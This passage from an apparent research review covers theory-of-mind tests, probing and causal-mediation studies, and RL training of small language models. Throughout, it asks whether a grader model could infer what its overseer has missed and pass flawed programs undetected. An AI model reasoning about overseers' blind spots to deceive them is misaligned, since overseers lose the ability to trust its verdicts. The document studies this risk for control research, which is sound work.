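As OLMo 2 got larger, it acquired a strong habit of picking the starting place after "thinks", which lowers control scores, but it also got better at using what the character had seen. The larger models showed a bigger difference between false-belief passages, where the character hadn't seen the move, and controls, where the character had. With action endings, the 13-billion-parameter model chose the starting place in 54% of false-belief passages and 10% of controls, a difference of 44 percentage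 points. With "thinks", the figures were 94% and 81%, a difference of 13 points. Averaged over the two endings, the difference was 3 points for the smallest model, 15 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 28 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 46 for the largest, compared with zero for the rule.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise say that the pattern does not rule out real reasoning about minds. They suggest that associations with the verb and the familiar plot sometimes help such reasoning and sometimes interfere with it. Even so, they would credit a model with theory of mind only if it did equally well on true and false beliefs. This standard is demanding, since adults also find the true-belief passages somewhat harder.

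Readers have good reason to respond to "thinks", because it hints that the character may be wrong. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", not "Alex thinks" so. Trott and colleagues found that people respond to this hint in the same passages. They estimated that the odds of a person choosing the starting place were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after an action, which put people almost exactly in the middle of the 41 models. So responding to the verb doesn't show that a reader can't reason about beliefs. People differed from the models in that their answers depended much more on what the character had seen.

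Training after pretraining had mixed effects. Instruction tuning weakened the verb's influence, mostly by improving scores on false-belief passages that end in an action, while further training for long reasoning strengthened it. The result for long reasoning may be a poor guide to how such models behave in use, because the test doesn't let them write out their reasoning. In OLMo 2 32B, post-training clearly lowered scores on the controls. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that a model of this size may have learned the general plot of false-belief stories so well that it overlooks details that don't fit.

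They also tested the influence of the verb directly by steering the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B. They recorded the model's activations at the end of matching passages, one with "thinks" and one with an action, and took the difference. They then added this "think" direction to the model's activations while it read a passage from a plot they had not used to compute the direction. In passages with an action ending, this made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effects and also improved accuracy on the controls that contained "thinks". The effects were strongest in layers 10 to 12.

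However, adding the direction to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" made the model perform worse, perhaps because it was already near its maximum score and the addition only disrupted it. The experiment covers one model and one pair of phrasings, and verbs such as "believes" or "assumes" might behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that something the model encodes about the verb can change its answers, which accuracy scores alone could not establish.

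### What altered tests should measure

Two years later, in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Ullman, Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa traced much of the dispute to the unsettled question of whether a model must reach people's answers by similar computations or only match them. Researchers who find theory of mind in language models mostly look for matching answers, while those who deny it use altered stories to look for differences in method, so both can be right. Hu, Sosa and Ullman favour asking about method, and compare a model that passes a standard test to a robot programmed only to raise its arm if it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child notices a mark on its own forehead, but nobody would think it recognised itself.

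They also accept that a model can fail for reasons other than a lack of theory of mind. An altered story is usually longer and more complicated than the original, and it may test knowledge of transparent plastic as much as knowledge of minds. Its wording can also mislead. In one of the stories used by Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive holds audio files, "yet, confusingly," its label reads "video files". An engineer's boss then tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that a character will be confused, and a model that relies on this cue gets the answer wrong.

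Ullman assumed that such changes would not trouble anyone who has a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues later gave altered stories to people, who also did worse on them than on the originals. A model's failure on them is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks a theory of mind, since nobody concludes that the people lack one. The models still did significantly worse than the people, however.

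Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend that researchers state what a test demands besides the ability it targets, add controls for those demands, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. They also recommend examining models' computations and testing open models that stay fixed, because the developer of a closed model can train it to pass published items it once failed without changing how it handles others. Sahin, Webb and Frankland have since examined the computations of a 14-billion-parameter model in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026). They found that its attention heads (components that move information between words) track mismatches with reality in false photographs as well as in false beliefs.

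The two sides in this dispute have mostly argued about whether models have a *robust* theory of mind. Shapira and colleagues hold that a model that fails even one task does not have theory of mind in general. This is a sensible standard for anyone who needs a model to understand people reliably, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman agree that strict tests are appropriate where a failure could hurt a user. The capability-limit argument, however, holds only if the model fails in every situation where success would help it get around its overseers. A model that follows beliefs under some wordings but not others doesn't meet that condition. Ullman's sceptical presumption is a good guard against hype, but vetting a grader calls for the opposite presumption.

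### Newer models on altered stories

By 2026 the best models' training data included writing about these tests. One study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story with four containers. Alice leaves her violin in the blue one, and while she is away Beth moves the violin to the red one and rearranges all four. The study asked five models to predict how people would answer. GPT-4o-mini failed completely. GPT-5 predicted that 80–85% of people would choose the blue container, but the real figure was 59–71%. Between 46% and 62% of its written reasoning cited research findings, such as studies in which 80–90% of people choose the original container, though those studies typically used only two containers. GPT-5 was at least partly applying findings from the psychology literature to a story they didn't fit.

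de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by writing a new story for each of Ullman's alterations. They tested models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude, and scored the explanations as well as the answers. These models coped with the alterations more consistently than models that answer directly. The paper attributes the improvement to finding the correct solution more reliably, and not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. If that is right, models that failed the altered stories may often have been capable of the right answer without producing it consistently, and their failures were weak evidence of inability. The comparison is a loose one, though, since Claude was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could switch off entirely.

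Neither of these studies provides much evidence about small models, but *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) does, using a harder task. One character has a false belief about a colour, another character knows the truth, and the model has to report what the second thinks the first believes. Both colours appear in the text in random order, so a model can't succeed by copying the only colour available or the one it read last. Guessing between them would be right half the time.

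Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, and tended to report the true colour. Instruction-tuned models also failed until they reached about 7 billion parameters, and frontier models made no mistakes. Developers normally use instruction-tuned models as graders, so many of the smaller models in use are large enough to pass. The paper cautions that its results for the models that failed concern what a model displays when asked to complete a sentence, and do not prove that the underlying computation is missing.

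## Experiments on the internal workings of models

A model can fail a false-belief test even though its activations contain the right answer. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports a case of this in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of the test stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story has two versions, and Noor sees the swap in only one of them.

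Mistral chose the right one of two answers 95% of the time when the character saw the change, but only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when the character missed it. Zhu and colleagues gave the model each story together with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained a probe on each attention head to predict whether the character would believe the statement. Most probes did no better than guessing, but some in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

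Noor accepts a true statement about the milk if she saw the change and rejects it if she didn't. If a head encoded only whether the statement is true and, separately, whether she saw the change, a probe this simple could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. The best heads scored higher, so they seem to have encoded something closer to Noor's belief, although picking the best of many heads will have raised their scores somewhat.

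Zhu and colleagues then steered the best heads in the direction that represented "the character thinks this is true, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%, partly because more of its answers were unusable. It got both versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%. Random directions had almost no effect. In DeepSeek-7B, steering mostly changed which answer the model tended to give. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions right only 38% of the time, up from 37%.

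Mistral had computed more than its score of 33% suggested. Anyone who trusted it as a grader because of that score would have wrongly assumed that it lacked information it had but failed to use.

### How causal mediation works

Probes can't show which parts of a model produce its answers. Neither can a map of which words each head attends to, according to the research reviewed in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what happens to the answer. Causal mediation analysis does this one attention head at a time:

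1. Write two prompts that match except for one property, such as whether a character's belief is out of date.
2. Run the first prompt and save one head's output at the last token before the answer.
3. Run the second prompt, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the answer shifts towards the one that would be right if the property had changed.
5. Repeat this for every head and for many pairs of prompts.

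The choice of prompts matters a great deal. Sahin and colleagues used a story in which Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Asked where Alice would go to find the truck, a model should answer Elm Avenue. The right answer would also be Elm Avenue in a second story where Alice watches the truck move there from Juniper Lane, but her belief would then be up to date.

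If a head only carries the words "Elm Avenue", copying its output from the first story to the second should change nothing. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the copy should push the second answer towards Juniper Lane, which is the right answer to neither story. The score for each head is:

score = (Juniper − Elm, after copying) − (Juniper − Elm, before copying)

Here "Juniper" and "Elm" are the model's logits for the two answers, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If Elm Avenue leads by 6 logits before the copy and by 4 after it, the head's score is (−4) − (−6) = 2. Each one-logit increase in an answer's lead multiplies its odds over the other answer by about 2.7.

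### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues tested all 1,920 attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. When only the state of the belief changed, the heads that mattered most were mainly in layers 29 to 35. The researchers call these divergence heads because they signal that a representation differs from the current state of the world. When only the right answer changed, the heads that mattered most were retrieval heads, which fetch the answer and were mainly in layers 36 to 46.

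A third set of prompts combined the changes made in the first two. Each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the first two sets. Across all heads, the correlation between this sum and the actual effects was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence effects alone and 0.72 for the retrieval effects alone. Shuffling the heads within each layer destroyed most of the match, so the match depends on individual heads and not just on which layers are active. The effects add only approximately, since the best fit gave the retrieval effects a weight of about 0.8 instead of 1.

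Part of the study removes the character. In one version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. Another version is a few lines of Python. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, which can go out of date like a photograph or a belief because later changes to `a` don't affect it. The command `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so changes to `a` show up in `b` too.

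Largely the same divergence heads were involved in all three versions. Their effects in the belief version correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph version and at 0.87 with those in the code version. Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of these heads, using the average difference between outdated and up-to-date cases as the direction. On belief questions, directions taken from photographs shifted the answer by 23.2 logits more than random directions did, compared with 20.9 for directions taken from beliefs and 15.6 for those taken from code. The same directions had almost no effect when assigned to the wrong heads.

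The belief direction transferred less well to the other tasks. It had 68% as much effect on photograph questions as the photograph direction did, and 36% as much effect on code questions as the code direction did. The tasks share a signal, but each probably also has a signal specific to it.

Sahin and colleagues point out a flaw in the stories. The outdated answer is always the place mentioned first, so the heads might only encode an instruction to pick the first place. To check this, they wrote pairs of programs in which the right answer sat at the same position. Copying the heads' outputs still shifted the answers about 90% to 100% as much as it did without matched positions. This is good evidence against that explanation for code, but the belief stories still have the flaw. In another analysis, position in the text matched the divergence heads' outputs better than divergence did, so position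 probably plays some part.

They also tested how the signal reaches the retrieval heads. Removing it from false-belief prompts after layer 41 shifted those heads' attention from the truck's old location towards its current one, and adding it to true-belief prompts had the opposite effect. These changes had less effect on the model's final answers. Adding the signal produced the outdated answer in only 31% of true-belief prompts, and removing it produced the up-to-date answer in only 5% of false-belief prompts. Much of the information about the belief must therefore reach the answer by other routes.

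Sahin and colleagues partly replicated these findings in Gemma-2-27B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 27 billion parameters. It has the same two groups of heads in the same order, the effects add up about as well, and the divergence heads for beliefs and photographs overlap. They did not repeat the steering experiments in Gemma. They checked whether its heads' outputs distinguish copied lists from renamed ones, but not whether those heads change the answers about code.

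### Keeping track of who believes what

A signal that a belief is out of date has limited use unless the model also tracks whose belief it is. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same Qwen model that Sahin and colleagues used, do this. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

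The models mark each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, a model uses their markers to find the marker for the second drink, then uses that marker to find the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback because the model retrieves information it stored earlier in the text.

An experiment on Llama 3 70B confirmed the last step. The correct answer for the original story was coffee, the second drink. A matched story had new drinks and a different order, and its answer was tea, the first drink. Copying late-layer activations from the matched story into the model's run on the original changed the answer to tea. Copying activations from layers 34 to 52 instead changed it to beer, the first drink in the original story. At that stage, the activations encoded "the first drink" but did not yet contain the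 drink's name.

If the story includes a statement that Bob can observe Carla, another lookback adds information about Carla to the model's representation of Bob's beliefs. A grader would need something close to this to distinguish the beliefs of two reviewers who have read different files.

Prakash and colleagues chose these models because they did well on the stories, and traced the mechanism only in stories the models got right. Many other models did badly, as this selection from the paper's results shows. The last column is for stories that state who can see whom.

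| Model | Parameters (billions) | Visibility not mentioned | Visibility stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 7 | 95% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 8 | 72% | 31% |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruction-tuned | 13 | 52% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 14 | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 14 | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 27 | 53% | 39% |
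| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 70 | 95% | 92% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than a Gemma model almost four times its size. Instruction tuning more than doubled the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's score when the story stated who could see whom. The study can't show whether the weaker models lack the lookbacks or have them but use them unreliably.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* examines models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Its prompts state both a belief and a fact, such as that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. One component of the activations holds the colour, whether it was stated as a belief or a fact. A separate component, active when the model processes the question, selects the believed colour or the real one. In OLMo 2 7B, deleting the component that selects beliefs cut accuracy on belief questions from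 96% to zero, while deleting a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

Models also use this machinery to answer questions that are not about beliefs. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied three models of about 3 billion parameters. They trained a component to control answers about one kind of unreal or absent situation, such as a hypothetical one, and it also gave them considerable control over answers about beliefs, fiction and the past.

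### Parameters that false-belief scores depend on

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, studied theory of mind by damaging models. They estimated how much each parameter affected performance on false-belief tasks and their controls, and excluded the parameters that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. They then overwrote the remaining parameters with the largest estimated effects, which made up between 0.0002% and 0.005% of all the model's parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.001% is 80,000 parameters.

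Overwriting the sensitive parameters lowered the false-belief score of Llama 3 8B from 48% to 20% on stories with a moved object, and from 66% to 32% on stories with a mislabelled container. Overwriting the same number of random parameters had almost no effect. Petrova (2025) called the sensitive parameters "primarily dedicated to social reasoning" in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, a news report on the published version of the study.

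The results don't support that description. Wu and colleagues tested 14 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all of which encode word order in the same common way. On average, the damage lowered false-belief scores by about 9 percentage points and true-belief control scores by about 13. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the score on mislabelled containers from 18.5% to 54.5%. Most of the models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word and at a general knowledge test. For each model, Wu and colleagues reported whichever amount of damage lowered the average score most, so these figures are close to a worst case.

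Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way the models encode word order. Models of this kind direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, which seems to act as a store for attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The damage disturbed this pattern. In their example, a head in Llama 3 8B that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to punctuation such as commas. A model that loses track of word order will confuse who moved what, a mistake that greatly lowers its score on false-belief stories. The fifteenth model, Jamba-1.5-Mini, doesn't encode word order the way the others do, and its average score rose from 62% to 63%.

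*Mechanist* (2026) used a similar measure of sensitivity to look for whole attention heads that matter for beliefs, and found some in Pythia 1B. Disabling these heads hurt the model's performance on the study's belief tasks more as pretraining went on. Pythia models of that size scored at chance on the 192 passages, so part of the mechanism may be in place well before a model can pass a demanding test.

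### Neither memorised stories nor a faculty for minds

The heads behind Qwen's answers to false-belief stories were also involved with Python lists, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised the stories' plots. They were not much less involved with photographs, which counts against a dedicated faculty for understanding minds. Psychologists have some evidence for such a faculty in people, since one brain region responds more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no counterpart in Qwen, but say one might exist elsewhere in the model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) also reports evidence that theory of mind and working out what a speaker means are not isolated abilities.

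The distinction between having an ability and relying on a cue is therefore too coarse. The word "thinks" is a shallow cue because it gives no information about what the character saw. A signal that a record is out of date is different because it depends on whether the change reached the character, which also determines the right answer. This signal generalises well beyond stories, but it isn't specific to minds, and a model could have it while understanding very little about people.

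Such a signal might also explain some of the mixed results on altered stories. When Sam looks at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", no information becomes outdated. The model has to infer that she noticed the popcorn, and a mechanism for comparing old and new states would not help with that. This is only a guess, because Sahin and colleagues did not test their interventions on altered stories.

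The capability-limit argument depends mainly on what a model can do with the mechanism, whatever the mechanism is called. Even if a developer showed that a grader had no dedicated mechanism for reasoning about minds, the grader might still be able to work out what its overseer has missed.

### From stories to a real overseer

Suppose a grader approves a program, and the overseer who will read the verdict has seen only a log from before the last edit. The log is an outdated copy, like Alice's belief or the list `b`. A mechanism that works on code as well as stories could plausibly detect that the log is outdated without treating the overseer as a character. In this respect, the general mechanism is more worrying than one that worked only on stories about dolls and marbles would be.

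However, these experiments don't test most of what a grader would have to do. The models are told who saw what and then asked about it, whereas a grader would have to infer from scattered hints that someone is checking, and then consider what that person knows without being asked. The models in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* did not tend to answer from Anna's perspective unprompted. When a question mentioned neither her belief nor reality, they usually gave the real colour. A grader would also need a motive and a plan.

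Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule for assigning objects to two people by colour. Altering one component always changed the colour the model reported but never the person it chose. Altering a different component always changed the person, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The two effects were less separate in a second model, and the task did not involve beliefs. But if beliefs work the same way, what the grader says when asked what its overseer knows could differ from the view that guides its choices.

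The evidence for a general mechanism is also narrow. Sahin and colleagues used three story plots and one type of program, each with a single change and two possible answers. With only two answers, the tests can't show whether the signal identifies a particular place or just makes the model favour the older one. They did not test beliefs that change several times, or beliefs about beliefs, which a grader would need to track to anticipate an overseer who expects to be deceived. Both of their models were instruction-tuned and mid-sized, so the results are weak evidence about a 3-billion-parameter grader or the base models that failed so many of the earlier tests.

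More plots and more models would help with this, but a direct test would have to put the model in the role of a grader, and none of these studies ran one. Researchers could write pairs of grading tasks that differ only in whether the overseer has seen the latest version of the work, then copy the divergence heads' outputs from one task to the other. If the verdicts changed, the mechanism would be at work in grading, the setting that matters here.

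## Training small models on theory-of-mind tasks

Shlegeris's proposed quiz was partly a training experiment, because developers would train a model on some of the questions and score it on the rest. Training can answer some questions about a model's abilities that prompting can't. If a little training brings out an ability that carries over to new kinds of task, the model was probably close to having that ability already, and developers should not rely on the model lacking it. If the model improves only on questions like those it trained on, it has probably learned the patterns of that data.

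Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model attempts each question several times, usually writing out some reasoning first. A simple program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

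### One model, seven training mixes

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters) on three datasets. Hi-ToM contains template stories about moved objects, with questions up to fourth order (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks). FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss part of what is said. ExploreToM is the collection of deliberately difficult stories by Sclar and colleagues. Sarangi and Salam trained the model on each dataset alone, on each pair, and on all three together, using 900 training questions per dataset.

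Training on FANToM alone raised the model's FANToM score from 20.5% to 91.5%. The task is a choice between two answers, so 20.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The untrained model seems to have had a strong bias towards the wrong answer, and some of the gain may come from removing that bias.

None of this carried over to OpenToM, a set of longer stories that Sarangi and Salam kept out of training. The seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on it. The untrained model scored 59.2% when prompted to reason step by step and 55.3% without that prompt. All seven trained models beat 55.3%, but 59.2% is the fairer comparison because they also wrote out their reasoning.

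The model trained on FANToM did not transfer its skill to a new question about the same kind of conversation. When asked to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, while the untrained model with step-by-step prompting scored 43.0%. Scores should be lower on lists than on the two-way choice because a list requires several correct judgments, but a model that had learned to follow who knew what should have done at least a little better than the untrained one.

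### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

Sarangi and Salam also trained the model on Hi-ToM questions of particular orders. The table shows some of the results; those for the untrained model are with step-by-step prompting.

| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First-order questions | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
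| Fourth-order questions | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First- to third-order questions | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data, and worst on first-order ones. We would expect the opposite, since anyone who can work out what Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks should easily work out what Ella thinks. The model was probably using a method that doesn't build up from simple beliefs to nested ones.

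An example shows how such a method could work. In a story printed by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, five people are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves first. The others leave one at a time, and some of them move the tomato before they go. Everyone sees what happens until they leave, so the others all know that Ella last saw the tomato in the red envelope, and that is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks it is. (Benjamin later tells Ella something different, but in private, so Gracie doesn't know.)

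In a simple story like this, the answer to a nested question is wherever the object was when the first of the named characters left. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so at least one of them was among the first two to leave, and the answer is an early location. A first-order question might be about any of the five, so its answer could be an early or a late location. A model that had learned to favour early locations would do well on fourth-order questions and badly on first-order ones, much like the model trained only on fourth-order questions.

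Sarangi and Salam suspected a pattern in the templates but did not identify it. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) report one in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. A rule based only on where the object was when one particular character left the room correctly answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. They also saw the same reversal in their own training, with scores above 95% on third- and fourth-order questions and 89.5% on the easier ones. The rule has some connection to beliefs, since when characters leave determines what they see. But it should fail when a character can learn about later events another way, such as by looking through a window or hearing from a friend.

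Scores on Hi-ToM also depend on format. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B scored much higher without the multiple-choice options, so some of the gain from training could come from learning to handle the options.

Sarangi and Salam changed their title to a question for the conference version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026). RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method described above. They still conclude that small models struggle to develop a general theory of mind, but they now report that scores on unseen tests sometimes improved. These improvements appeared unpredictably during training and did not extend to other unseen tests, and they say the likely explanation is narrow overfitting. The question is the better title because one 7-billion-parameter model and three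 flawed datasets could not support the flat negative in the 2025 title.

### Large gains at half a billion parameters

Lu and colleagues got more encouraging results. They used reinforcement learning (RL) to train five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM (up to third order) and ExploreToM. They also tried plain supervised training, which trains the model to produce the correct answers it is shown, without reasoning or trial and error. The table gives results for four of the models on fourth-order Hi-ToM questions and on ToMi, an older set of template stories that was not in the training data.

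| Parameters (billions) | Fourth-order: untrained | RL | Supervised | ToMi: untrained | RL | Supervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 24% | 86% | 88% | 29% | 54% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 89% | 86% | 54% | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 28% | 88% | 93% | 48% | 80% | 80% |
| 7 | 29% | 83% | 94% | 55% | 74% | 81% |

The models also improved on ExploreToM stories rewritten as natural prose, although they had trained only on the bare versions. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45% to 75% with reinforcement learning and to 78% with supervised training.

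The written reasoning of the half-billion-parameter model suggests that it did not learn to follow four levels of belief from a few thousand questions. In one example, the trained model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions as its reasoning, then gave the same answer as the largest model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and found it in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

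The largest model, a 7-billion-parameter version built for long texts, kept writing out who had seen what. GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77% when Lu and colleagues gave it this reasoning with the conclusion removed. Reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 56%. So the larger model had learned to write something informative about the stories, even if answering the questions didn't require it.

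Supervised training, unlike reinforcement learning, reduced the models' scores on a test of school mathematics almost to zero, which suggests that they had learned to give a short, immediate answer to any question.

### Where the two studies disagree

In both studies, training produced large gains on fourth-order questions that the model had not seen, and both teams suspected that the datasets could be solved without reasoning about minds. The studies differ mainly in what they count as a new task. Lu and colleagues tested their models on datasets similar to the training data, where a shortcut learned in training might still work. Sarangi and Salam used OpenToM, whose stories and questions differ more from the training data, and found almost no transfer.

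ToMi is a weaker test of transfer than it looks. Zhong and colleagues found that two rules based on words in the question reach 75% on it. One rule is to give the last container mentioned when the question says "really". Those questions ask for facts, so a model can answer them correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs. Nine of the ten models that Lu and colleagues trained scored between 74% and 81%. They may not have used these rules, but a model could get similar scores with little more than the rules.

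Neither study shows what a small model would learn from data that rewarded only real belief tracking. If a shortcut earned the same reward, training would have done little to teach Sarangi and Salam's model to track beliefs, so its failure on OpenToM may reflect the training data more than the limits of the model. They also trained only one size of model. Lu and colleagues trained more sizes but did not use a test as different from the training data as OpenToM.

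### Training on better data

Zhong and colleagues checked eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts. They asked a strong model to propose simple rules, tested each rule on new questions, and looked for wording that gave away the answer. Four datasets failed (Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi), while OpenToM passed. The four that failed include all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets and both training sets used by Lu and colleagues.

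They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on ExploreToM and OpenToM. The scores below are for reinforcement learning with written reasoning. ToMATO, a set of conversations, also passed the check.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploreToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 94.3% |
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% |

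The first two rows repeat Sarangi and Salam's finding that training on ExploreToM made their model worse at Hi-ToM. The last two rows show that the same 7-billion-parameter model can transfer some of what it learns when the training data has no obvious shortcut. The gain on ToMATO is small, and the larger gain on ExploreToM is less convincing because ExploreToM failed the shortcut check. Supervised training on OpenToM lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%. Shortcuts also help explain why Lu and colleagues found supervised training as good as reinforcement learning, since memorising the pattern is enough on data that contains them.

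Zhong and colleagues also changed a detail in each story so that the right answer flipped, much as Ullman had done. The model trained by reinforcement learning on OpenToM fell from 89% to 81%, and the supervised model fell from 83% to 66%. The researchers acknowledge that their check may have missed some shortcuts, but a model that relied entirely on a shortcut would probably have scored below 81%.

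Two other projects built training data for theory of mind. *ToM-Synth* (Hou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 27,648 synthetic items improved models of several families and sizes on tests of theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social common sense. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on only 700 difficult questions. Rewarding correct answers alone raised the model's score on one unseen test, SimpleToM, from 54% to 90%, but lowered its Hi-ToM score from 56% to 53%. With rewards for sound and concise reasoning as well, the model improved on all six unseen tests, though by less than a percentage point on two of them, and reached 66% on Hi-ToM. Larger models helped to judge the reasoning, so the 4-billion-parameter model may have learned some of this ability from them rather than nearly having it already.

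Model size still affects performance on the better data. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to write a short if-then rule before answering, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it". It tested each model on unseen questions from the dataset that model had trained on, a design close to that of Shlegeris's quiz.

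| Parameters (billions) | ToMi | OpenToM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 54% |
| 3 | 84% | 90% |
| 7 | 83% | 91% |
| 14 | 86% | 93% |

On ToMi, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, came within eight points of one 28 times its size. On OpenToM, where the question was whether a character thinks an object is still in its original place, the two smallest models learned almost nothing. A developer's conclusion about whether a model this small can follow beliefs would therefore depend on which benchmark they used. Even the poor OpenToM result doesn't show that it can't, because supervised training got the same two models to 66% and 69% on that benchmark.

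### When training brings out nothing

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) examined whether models lack theory-of-mind abilities or have them but fail to use them. On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B could say what a character knew 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. A grader planning around its overseer would need to make this kind of prediction. Most of the improvement came without training, as reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%. Adding a few steps of training on a related question raised it to 69.7%.

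Brief training left Qwen2.5-7B's score on OpenToM unchanged at 40.5%, but the model scored 60.4% when its prompt included the same training questions and answers. These examples came from the same group of stories as the test question, so they may have given away part of the answer. Saxena and colleagues caution that a gain does not prove the model already had the knowledge, nor does a lack of gain prove it is incapable. Still, if they had tried only brief training, they would have seen no sign that this model could do better.

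## Planning and carrying out many steps

A grader that can work out what its overseer has missed might still need a plan to pass several flawed programs without detection, so low scores on planning tests could support the capability-limit argument. But researchers use "planning" for different abilities. Some tests measure whether a model can find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and others measure whether it can carry out a sequence it is given. In a third group, researchers look inside the model for signs that it prepares a later word while writing an earlier one. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, and a grader may not need all of these abilities.

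### Finding a plan

*PlanBench* (2022) is a set of planning tests for language models. In one of its puzzles, Blocksworld, the model must plan how to rearrange blocks by moving one at a time. Suppose a yellow block sits on a red one, with a blue block and an orange block beside them on the table, and the goal is to have red on blue. The model has to unstack yellow, put it down, pick up red and stack it on blue. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, according to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). GPT-4 did better than the older text-davinci-002 but still fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests.

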